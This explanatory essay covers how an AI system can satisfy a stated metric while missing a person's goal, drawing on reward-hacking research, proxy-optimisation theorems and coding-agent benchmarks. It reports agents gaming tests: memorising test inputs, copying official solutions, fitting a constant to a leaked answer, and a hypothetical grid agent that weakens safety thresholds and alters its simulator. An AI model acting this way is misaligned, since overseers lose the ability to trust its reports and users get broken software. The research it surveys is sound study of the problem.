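# Technically correct but wrong in context: the gap between an AI system's stated metric and a person's goal

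## What it means to satisfy the metric and miss the goal

The *stated metric* is the criterion an AI system is given or scored on, such as a set of automated tests, a running time or a user's rating. The *intended goal* is what the person who assigned the work wants from it, whether or not they have said it or could yet say it. People use metrics because the two usually overlap a good deal, but a system can meet every criterion and still produce a result the person does not want. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from software, because software metrics are explicit and someone can check afterwards whether the code did what its users needed.

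Suppose a company has a function that takes nine seconds to build a sales report, and a developer asks a coding agent to speed it up. (A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits it, runs commands and submits a finished change.) The agent adds caching, so the function stores its result and returns the stored copy for the next hour. Repeat calls now take a few milliseconds, and all the tests pass. However, a billing module uses the same function to calculate what customers owe, and it depends on current data. It now issues invoices from figures that may be an hour old. The new code is also hard to follow because the rules for discarding the stored copy are mixed in with the rules for building the report.

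A change like this can get past both tests and review. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests catch regressions, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it, but only in behaviour that somebody thought to test. In the example, the tests checked the report just after the function had built it, when the stored copy was still correct, and no test recorded a new sale and then ran the billing. Once a change is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code, which the project's maintainers read and either merge into the codebase or decline. A maintainer who had only the report file open could easily have merged this change.

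Many teams also compute static-analysis metrics, which score code without running it. Examples include the number of style warnings and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every added "if"). Teams watch these scores particularly during refactoring, when they restructure code to improve it without changing what it does. The scores are an imperfect proxy for readability. Splitting one function into six gives each piece a lower complexity score than the original, even if a reader must now jump between six places to understand the code.

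### Three sources of the gap

The readability of the code in the example is an *unencoded quality*, something the developer cares about that the stated metric doesn't measure. A clear cache and a tangled cache get the same timing and pass the same tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of information, because a score compresses many qualities into one number and very different outputs can receive the same number. Its example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed grader cannot tell apart. If the worse output is also easier to produce, pressure to score well favours it, and formal models give conditions under which an optimiser will reduce a quality the metric omits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to put everything in a house where it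 belongs but rewards it for reducing visible clutter. The robot could earn that reward by hiding things under tables.

The stale invoices have a different cause. The agent did not know that the billing module called this function. Everyone at the company would have agreed that invoices should be correct, and another repository may even have had tests for them. A human contractor who shared all of the developer's values but had never heard of the billing module could have made the same change. Adding a readability score would not have prevented the mistake, though searching for every caller of the function might have.

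Finally, the developer never said how old the figures in a report may be. "Speed it up" is underspecified because it leaves open choices that the developer would care about, including whether the first call must be fast or only the repeat calls. The developer may have known the answer and not thought to give it, in which case the agent would have learned it by asking one question. Or the developer may never have considered the matter, and formed a preference for fresh figures only when a customer complained. In that case, a question beforehand might have started the developer thinking, but the developer had no settled answer to give.

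### Where the metric comes in

A metric can shape a model's work during training, before a developer types anything. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Wang and colleagues sort the common methods by where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. A variant replaces the people with another AI system, whose blind spots then pass into the reward. Another method scores outputs with programs, usually by running unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) when the output is code. Wang and colleagues point out that program-based rewards, which can look safe because they don't depend on anyone's taste, are narrow. They check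 the final answer and ignore how the model got there. Training on tests alone would have done little to steer a model away from writing a tangled cache.

People also use metrics to evaluate finished systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automated grader, and people use the scores to choose between models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) explains that most graders look at observable outcomes, such as whether an expected file exists or the tests pass. A programmed grader can therefore miss anything its developers did not encode. Graders built from language models can judge more kinds of behaviour, but they are inconsistent and tend to give undeserved credit. One partial remedy is to add hidden tests, which are automated checks that the system cannot see while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026)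 gives an agent visible tests of single features and withholds tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and the hidden tests use queries that do all three at once.

In daily use there is often no grader, only the wording of a request and any tests the project already has. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, distinguishes *instruction misalignment*, where the agent does not correctly carry out what the developer explicitly asked for, from *intention misalignment*, where it does not work out what the developer meant beyond the literal words. The caching change is an example of intention misalignment. The analysis counts a failure only if the developer objects in the conversation, so it misses cases where a developer quietly deletes the agent's code or a billing fault comes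 to light a week later.

### Plain errors and reward hacking

The gap between metric and goal differs from a plain error, in which the work fails the metric itself. The developer would have known at once if a test had caught the cached report showing last month's totals, or if the function had still taken nine seconds. But with the caching change, every signal the developer looked at was good.

It also differs from *reward hacking*, in which a system gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the grader or its environment. If the agent had found the script that times the function and made the function return an empty report whenever that script called it, the measured time would have been excellent, but nobody would have gotten the report any faster. In the original example, the function did become faster on repeat calls, and the tests were valid but covered too little.

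Researchers define reward hacking differently. Wang and colleagues use the term for any case where optimisation raises the score while degrading what the developers really want, which covers much of the gap between metric and goal. Luo and colleagues use a much stricter definition. They start with "unearned" passes, where an agent received full credit without doing the intended task. They call such a pass reward hacking only if the record shows a concrete way around the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a bearing on the grade. In one of their cases, the agent had learned the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant to make its calculation produce a result that began with them. They count this as a hack. In another, the agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the task's scoring criteria required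 an existing one. That pass was also unearned, but it resulted from a weak grader.

The strict definition requires inferring intent from a log, and careful readers disagree about intent. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 34 when they only had to separate legitimate passes from unearned ones, and on 31 when they also had to say which unearned passes were hacks. The same person judged more harshly in every disagreement. The sample is small, but the two seem to have applied different thresholds to the same concept.

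*Incident-Arena* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree. A language model reads each run and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1, where 0.3 marks an attempt and 0.85 an exploit. One example of an exploit is an agent that intentionally passes off a temporary recovery as a durable fix. The caching case is close to this, and the same code would count as a hack if the agent had known that billing needed fresh data and had cached anyway because no test would detect the problem.

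Other studies classify reward hacking by what the agent does, regardless of intent. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts tampering with the tests as reward hacking even when the agent's answer is correct, but doesn't count only reading the test files. Under this rule, an agent can hack the reward and still produce the result the person wanted. The caching change is the opposite case, because it missed the person's goal without any reward hacking.

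It is equally hard to distinguish satisfying the metric but missing the goal from plain error. Zhao and colleagues subtract an agent's pass rate on hidden tests from its pass rate on visible ones and call any positive difference reward hacking. This measure includes both a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs and programs whose features work individually but fail together, which could be poor engineering. The written specification required the features to work together, so these programs pass the visible tests but fail the specification. Whether they are plain errors depends on which of the two is treated as the stated metric. Zhao and colleagues also found larger differences in weaker models, which lack of skill explains at least as well as gaming does.

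On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks from real repositories, Luo and colleagues found hacks on 68% of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed and on none of those that its successor GPT-6 Astra passed. For Anthropic's models, the share fell from 73% with Fable 5 to 11% with Fable 5.1. Test conditions differed, so some of the drop may come from the set-up. Most of it came from agents no longer looking up the official solution in the project's version history. An agent that has stopped copying solutions can still write the caching change, and these figures provide very little evidence of how often it does.

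### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, often cited in discussions of proxies and goals, began as a remark about monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank's research found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. If that relationship held, the Bank could control money growth through interest rates and stop limiting lending directly, and in 1971 it changed its policy accordingly. Over the next two years the broad measure of money grew far faster than the relationship implied. Goodhart attributed much of this to the banks, which were now competing for deposits and offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Similar relationships failed in other countries, and the worst failure was nearly always in the measure that the central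 bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this into a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper on British monetary management as the first to mention Goodhart's law. The standard wording, which Goodhart (2006) returned to in an article on the European Central Bank, is that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it.

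The law describes what can happen in training. When a careful programmer writes code, passing the tests is decent evidence of quality, because the same care produces both. Once an algorithm searches for anything that passes, the evidence weakens. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

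- *Regressional*: the proxy and the goal are not the same thing, and the difference matters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values.
- *Causal*: the proxy does not cause the goal, so changing one may leave the other where it was. Clear code may tend to have low complexity scores, but lowering the score need not make code clear.
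- *Adversarial*: someone games the proxy on purpose.

How much harm comes from optimizing a measure depends on the kind of error in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes. The measure and the goal are then negatively correlated among the highest values of M, and picking the top scorers mostly means picking the largest errors. Some measures therefore remain useful as targets, despite the familiar slogan that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

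Goodhart's law also leaves much of the caching example unexplained. The agent made one change and did not search through thousands of candidates, and no regularity collapsed under pressure. The tests had never covered billing, so a careless human edit could have broken it in the same way. The law doesn't help with a goal the developer has not yet formed, because it applies only when there is already a goal for the measure to drift away from. *Embedded Agency* lists "We don't know what we want" as a separate problem and describes Goodhart's law as the effect that makes a misspecified goal worse.

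## What theory predicts when some of the qualities that matter are left out

In the caching example, the agent improved the speed the developer was measuring and sacrificed readability, which nobody was measuring. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this kind of trade-off mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They found conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete metric always ends up doing harm, whichever qualities the metric omits. Later work has questioned those conditions and shown that a metric can fail even when it omits nothing.

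### A shared budget

The model describes the state of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. For a piece of code, these might be its speed, its readability and how well it works with other modules. The person's true value U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

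The person gives the agent a metric Ũ that depends on J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the metric a proxy and the other attributes, which are the unencoded qualities, "unmentioned". The agent starts from some possible state, changes it little by little, and eventually makes Ũ as high as possible. The model includes no other assumptions about the agent, which has no aversion to readable code and no goal beyond the metric.

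Suppose a program has two qualities, speed and readability, which share 10 units of effort. Its true value is √speed + √readability, so each extra unit of a quality adds less than the one before. The metric counts only speed.

| Speed | Readability | Effort used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The program starts at (4, 4) with two units of effort unused. The agent spends them on speed, and true value rises from 4 to about 4.45. The metric helps at first because this step takes nothing away from readability. Once the budget is used up, the agent can make the program faster only by moving effort away from readability, for example by merging several small functions into one long one to save calls. At (6, 4), an extra unit of speed adds about 0.20 to true value and a lost unit of readability subtracts 0.25,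 so moving effort already lowers true value slightly. At (9, 1), speed adds 0.17 per unit and readability subtracts 0.50. True value is then back to 4, and moving the last unit of effort from readability to speed lowers it to about 3.16.

The speed score rises the whole way, so the developer cannot use it to find the turning point. Comparing the program before and after the work may not help either. At (8, 2) the program is worth about 4.24, up from the original 4, so the developer might well ask for more of the same. But the best possible split, (5, 5), is worth about 4.47, and the agent came within about 0.02 of that at (6, 4) before moving away.

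Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a similar curve from a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its designers reward revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Total value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Rewarding any other pair of attributes also leads to a drop eventually.

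### When the harm is certain

Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, if Ũ is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, and the agent's changes settle at a final state s\*, then s\*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k, where bₖ is that attribute's floor. If readability were still above its floor at s\*, the agent could remove a little of it and spend the freed effort on speed. That would raise the metric, so the optimisation would not have stopped at s\*. In the example the floor is zero, and the agent finishes at (10, 0).

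A quality's floor may be tolerable, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions for serious harm. For any level of true value u, consider the feasible states worth at least u, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}. Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Then for every u, every metric of the kind just described and every omitted quality k, there is a threshold B such that if the quality's floor bₖ is below B, optimisation eventually takes true value down to u or lower. The converse also holds. Roughly, the condition means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Since u can be any number, the possible loss has no limit, provided that the omitted quality can fall far enough.

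The proof resembles the one for Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest metric score among the feasible states worth at least u. From that state, as long as attribute k is above its floor, the agent can reduce k slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the metric includes. The new state scores higher than every feasible state worth at least u, so an agent that maximises the score must end in a state worth less than u.

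The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the value that a little more of it adds per unit of resource. The set is compact if every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, value (U) and resource use (C) are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed to increase any attribute a little never approach zero.

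The speed and readability example shows the harm clearly but falls outside Theorem 2, because its true value can never go below zero and compactness fails for any value function with a lower limit. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, treats this as a fault in the theorem, since optimising a metric can surely do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He also points out that Theorem 2 establishes only that harm would follow if the floor were low enough, not that any actual optimisation will do harm.

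Neth suggests a simpler condition, which he calls *Actual Balance*. Some omitted quality must start above its floor, and every possible state with that quality at its floor must be worse than the start. By Theorem 1, optimisation drives the quality to its floor, so the person ends up worse off. The condition holds from (4, 4), because a program with no readability is worth at most 3.16, which is less than the starting program. It fails from (2, 2), where the program is worth only 2.83. A developer with such slow, messy code would gain from an agent that removed the remaining readability, though the gain would be much smaller than the best available. On this account, a crude metric is most dangerous in well-maintained code.

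A weaker condition, *Minimal Balance*, requires only that the best possible states keep some omitted quality above its floor. It implies that the agent will miss the best state, but not that it will do worse than leaving things alone. In the example, the agent ends up about 1.31 short of the best state. Neth calls this shortfall the ideal proxy loss, and it is the most value the developer should give up to learn the true value function and optimise that instead.

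### Every quality included, but with the wrong weights

Adding the missing quality to the metric is the natural repair, but it may not be enough. Neth noted that a metric can include everything and still be too simple, for instance by giving two qualities equal weight when one matters more. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses what can go wrong when a metric rises with every attribute the person cares about but trades the attributes off at different rates than the person would. For example, if true value is 2a + b and the metric is a + 2b, the agent will tend to favour b where the person would favour a.

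Cross and colleagues' result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the attributes can vary only within a bounded range, some metric that rises with every attribute will drive true value down to a level η or below if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less. Any such metric peaks on the frontier, because anywhere else the agent could raise one attribute without lowering any other. They also show how to construct such a metric with its only peak at any given point on the frontier.

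They give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. The owners have trained it to maximize both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Expensive ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. Every point on the frontier of possible trade-offs between the two maximizes some metric that includes both, even the point where the kitchen makes as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. Training the agent on both goals therefore didn't guarantee a compromise between them, though the owners may have expected one.

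How much a wrong weight matters depends on the form of the metric. If the developer in the earlier example scores the agent on 1.1 × speed + readability, each unit of effort that moves from readability to speed raises the score by 0.1, so the agent moves all of them and finishes at (10, 0), as if the metric had ignored readability. The metric 2√speed + √readability overweights speed by a factor of two, a much larger error, yet its peak is at (8, 2), where the program is worth about 4.24 and the developer is still better off than at the start. The square roots protect readability because, unlike in a plain weighted sum, each unit of it adds more to the score as it becomes scarce.

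A metric can also be right about almost every state but wrong about the one it scores highest. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. The agent's values match people's on three of the settings, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. They also prove that in worlds that vary continuously, for any test of overall agreement, however strict, some metric will pass and still give its highest score to the worst state. Someone who checks a metric on typical cases would probably miss this error, but an optimiser searches for the highest-scoring state, which is where the error is.

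These proofs show that bad metrics exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not show such metrics are likely, and that estimating the likelihood would require knowing which metrics training tends to produce. They also say that the function behind their continuous result, which has a thin spike at the worst state, is not particularly natural. Including every attribute does at least ensure that the agent finishes on the frontier and does not waste resources.

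*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a small error that seems easier to make, which is to reward a step toward the goal as well as the goal itself. In its example, reaching the goal gives the agent a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can get a comparable reward. If the metric also gives M/20 for each moment in an intermediate state, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

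### Employees and contracts

Economists studied the same problem in employment. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the others. Paying teachers by test scores, for instance, gives them a reason to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. The employer may therefore do better to offer a weak bonus or a fixed salary, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes reward design for AI as closely related to this problem.

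A fixed salary works in Holmström and Milgrom's model because people do some of each task even without a bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent works only to raise its score, so it would have no reason to work on anything if that score were constant.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares trying to specify everything that matters to writing a complete contract, which would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars consider such contracts impossible in most cases. People cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court may be unable to verify the facts a clause depends on. Sometimes the parties leave gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels in AI for most of these reasons and conclude that misspecified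 rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. If two people agree on 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Such contracts work because law and custom supply the missing terms. Nothing comparable fills the gaps in a reward function. A human playing a boat-racing game would assume that they should finish the race. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in such a game, the system circled around the targets that gave points and never finished.

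"Speed it up" is also an incomplete contract. A human contractor who delivered stale invoices could hardly defend them by saying the developer never asked for correct ones. A literal optimiser, however, optimises only what its metric includes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on systems that fill gaps in instructions as people do, by drawing on the surrounding norms and institutions.

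### Remedies and their costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that may not change any quality the metric omits. With readability held at 4, the agent can go from (4, 4) to at most (6, 4), which secures nearly all of the available gain. Raising the metric then always raises true value, as long as the metric values the included attributes correctly given the levels of the omitted ones. The restriction prevents more improvement when the starting point is badly balanced. At (1, 9) there is no unused effort, so the agent can do nothing, although moving four units from readability to speed would raise the program's value from 4 to 4.47. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because somebody has to tell the agent what to leave alone, and the list of things people care about is long and partly unknown.

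The person can instead change the metric during the work. In the model, the person inspects the state at regular intervals and then keeps the metric, replaces it or switches the agent off. Inspection alone is not enough, because between inspections a careless agent might destroy a lot of readability for a tiny gain in speed. Against the worst such agent, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it never gives up more of an omitted quality than necessary.

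With an efficient agent, a metric built from the most sensitive attributes is safe for small changes. At (6, 4), an extra unit of readability is worth more than an extra unit of speed, so the developer would switch the metric to readability. The agent would then move back toward (5, 5), where the developer should stop it. This requires constant attention, because the guarantee covers only small changes from the current state and the person has to return before the agent goes beyond them. An agent that rewrites forty files between two inspections has probably already done so.

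Combining the two remedies can produce the best possible state. At each inspection, the person rewards only the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others fixed. Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and know how much each adds to true value; people use metrics because they cannot do this.

His more modest rule is to optimise the best metric available, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better metric. The person needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but the rule doesn't guarantee reaching the best state or even improving on the start. It also depends on the person noticing the decline in time. A developer who reads the new code might notice that it has become tangled, but stale invoices could go out for a week before anyone complained.

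### Weak optimisers with knowledge of human standards

These theorems assume a system that optimises relentlessly, which is very different from a coding agent that makes one change and stops. The agent's training data also includes many code reviews in which people explain why they dislike tangled code. The theorems may therefore describe a kind of system that nobody is using.

The point about weak optimisation has some theoretical support. Marklund and colleagues model an agent that maximises λ times its expected score minus a penalty for departing from a default behaviour, so a small λ means weak optimisation. They measure, in bits, how much information a metric carries about the person's preferences. They prove that for any limit above zero bits, however low, there is some metric within the limit and some λ with which the agent does better than the default. The proof requires only that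 some default behaviours sometimes turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, does not show how to find the right λ or whether the metric at hand is suitable.

They argue that catastrophe comes from an agent's competence. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single pull request accepted. But most outages are protective shutdowns, so a highly capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

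Marklund and colleagues mention that AI developers already often limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or by stopping the training early. This resembles the employer's weak bonus, with the pretrained model's habits in place of the worker's own motivation. Limiting optimisation also limits what the model can achieve, and the protection may fail if large errors in the metric are too common, a problem that Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2024) analysed.

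Weak optimisation makes each step smaller, but a small step can still go the wrong way. The agent in the example helped at first only because two units of effort were unused. If another developer had already brought the program to (6, 4), a single small step to (7, 3) would have lowered its value from 4.45 to 4.38. A series of requests for small steps like this over several months could take the program along the same path as one strong optimiser. Training can also apply much more optimisation pressure than a single request does. Neth cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained against a simplified reward model and found a similar improvement followed by decline.

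The behaviour of a finished model is less clear. Marklund and colleagues note that a model whose parameters no longer change is not explicitly optimising anything, but they leave open whether it acts as if it were. Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap in weaker models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger optimisation causes most of the present problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent gives readability no weight at all. If training has left a model with some preference for readable code, it no longer pursues speed alone, and the more relevant question is whether it weighs the two correctly. With diminishing returns, as in the calculation above, even a large error in the weights can leave the developer better off than before. But knowing human standards helps only if the model acts on them. The proofs would still hold if the agent knew exactly how much the developer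 valued readability, because that knowledge doesn't affect its score.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that general knowledge can close the gap when the agent is very capable. They prove that a safe metric must carry at least D/p bits of information about the person's preferences. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. A small p makes the requirement enormous because the metric has to identify a long list of safe outcomes in case the first ones are out of reach. They suggest a coding agent might need millions or billions of them.

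This theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In an extended version, the agent can generalise perfectly among similar outcomes but not at all between dissimilar ones, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays about as large. Neither version covers a general standard such as "people dislike tangled code", which applies across programs that otherwise have little in common. The researchers leave other forms of generalisation to future work, so the theorem does not establish how far a language model's knowledge of human standards can make up for an incomplete metric.

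## Tests with hidden checks: how a local fix breaks distant code

In the theory, an omitted quality suffers because it competes with the measured one for the same resources. The caching example involved almost no such competition. The developer could have had both a fast report and correct invoices, for instance if the billing module had bypassed the stored copy. The invoices went stale because the agent lacked the information that billing used the function. Hidden tests let researchers measure how often agents break code in this way.

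### What the text of a program leaves out

The fault comes from an undocumented dependency. Before the change, the report function always used current data, and whoever wrote the billing module noticed this and relied on it. Large programs accumulate many such dependencies. For example, one module may need another to return results in a certain order, or to define a name that the first module uses.

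Visible tests rarely cover such dependencies. People mostly write tests for behaviour they intended or bugs they have seen, so behaviour that has always held by accident is the least likely to have a test.

The agent also writes its own tests, but it bases them on the same understanding of the request that produced the code. It won't test billing if it doesn't know about billing, and if it has misread the request, its tests will probably confirm the misreading.

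Reading the code more carefully may not be enough either. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding, which he called a theory, of how the program relates to the world it serves and why each part is the way it is. He thought that code and documentation could not fully convey this understanding. In one of his examples, a group had to extend a compiler that another group had written. The new group had the code, full documentation and the original group's advice, but several of its proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length and added patches that would have ruined the design. The original group saw the problem at once and could suggest simple changes that fitted the existing structure.

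Naur wrote about people and drew on a few cases. But a coding agent that starts each task in a new conversation is in much the same position as the second group, even when it wrote the earlier code.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from parse_crontab, a Python project that reads schedules for recurring jobs. The first task was to make the project work under Python 3, which dropped some names that Python 2 had, including `xrange`, a function for looping over numbers. The project's developers had fixed this for the whole file by adding a few lines at the top that gave `xrange` a meaning under Python 3 and defined a new name, `_number_types`, for the kinds of number the code accepts. The agent (Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash) rewrote only the lines in one function that used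 the old names.

Both versions passed the tests for this task and for the next one. Later commits from the project's history then added code elsewhere in the file that used `xrange` and `_number_types`. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' version. When it started from its own version, 8 of the 10 tests failed because the file did not define those two names.

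The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since the developers who wrote the newer code could see their own definitions and would presumably have written it differently without them. But no test that existed at the time of the first task could have distinguished the two patches. A reviewer might have preferred the developers' patch because it dealt with the whole file.

### Twenty requests on the same code

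Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied this problem over longer stretches of work in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made and tested. Language models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and three models from different companies checked that each request mentioned everything the tests required. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the developers' patches passed every hidden test at every step.

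An agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous request. When it submits a change, a grader runs the project's original tests and the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The grader skips tests for behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. The agent never learns the result, and the next request arrives either way. Cuadron and Gupta call a failure on the new request's own tests a *silent miss* and count regressions separately.

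Each of ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, 51% of attempts ended with code that passed all the tests, ranging from 39% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for its successor, Opus 5.5. Only 39% of attempts finished without a miss or regression along the way. Regressions occurred in 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model.

Cuadron and Gupta report an average success rate of 95% for single requests taken one at a time, on code where nothing is already broken. The rate falls to 66–84% in the chains, where a request counts as complete only if the agent has also repaired any earlier request whose tests were still failing. Under this rule, an agent that gets request 5 of 20 wrong, never repairs it and does everything else perfectly completes only 4 requests. Across all the first attempts, 73% of requests ended with every test passing, 18% failed only because of an older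 fault, and about 9% introduced a new fault. The lower range therefore largely measures how long faults stay in the code.

Even a small failure rate makes a long chain of requests unlikely to finish without a mistake. If the chance of a first failure is 5% at each request, the chance of completing twenty requests without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Cuadron and Gupta did the same calculation with each model's own rate, and the results were within three percentage points of the share of flawless chains they observed. Any worker who fails one task in twenty would show this part of the decline. Whether one mistake makes the next more likely is a separate question.

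To test that, they had the same model retry requests that came after a silent miss, this time starting from the developers' code. They needed this comparison because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder anyway.

| Model | Failure rate after a miss | Same requests, developers' code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 points (−2.2 to 20.4) |
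| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 points (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 points (12.4 to 27.2) |

The effect is clear for two of the three models but could be chance for Fable 5. A second case from Pan and colleagues shows how a mistake can spread. An agent had to add a function that reads a text, and it split the text in a way that lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. In the next, closely related task, the agent read its earlier code and copied the fault into a second place. When it started from the developers' code instead, it copied their correct method.

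In BOBA-Bench, 44% of the 1,645 first failures in a chain damaged existing behaviour, breaking at least one test that had passed before. In most of these (38.5% of all first failures), the new request's own tests all passed, so a grader that ran only those tests would have accepted the change. The other 56% of first failures failed only the new tests. A language model sorted the failures by cause, and regression was the most common label for first failures, partly because the scheme divides misses among several causes. These labels are rough, since two models chose the same label only 55% of the time in an earlier check.

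The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. Of the 731 regressions among the first failures, 624 broke a test for an earlier request in the same chain, typically about three requests back. In one chain, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (code that wraps a function to alter its behaviour). It searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve and found that the latest commit had only just added the decorators. It concluded that nobody could be relying on them yet and redesigned them. But it had written that commit itself to meet request 8, and two tests for that request then failed.

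Some of the hidden tests may be at fault. When a second model reran the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to the tests, because they were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. In some of these cases, the agent may have made a reasonable choice that the request left open. Still, another model or another attempt had passed 96% of these requests. The projects are also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain. The rates could be quite different in a large codebase, where an agent can read only a fraction of the callers.

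### Tests and reviews that repeat the mistake

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the misses came after a run in which every test passed. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. By the time the agents submitted, then, a passing result was very weak evidence that the work was correct. Testing may still have helped them find and fix other mistakes earlier.

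An agent can write a test that passes because of its own mistake. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it broke things. The agent had to remove the obsolete code without breaking anything still in use. In one project, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version needed, then wrote a test to check that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's own tests, which had passed before the deletion, failed because it called the missing method.

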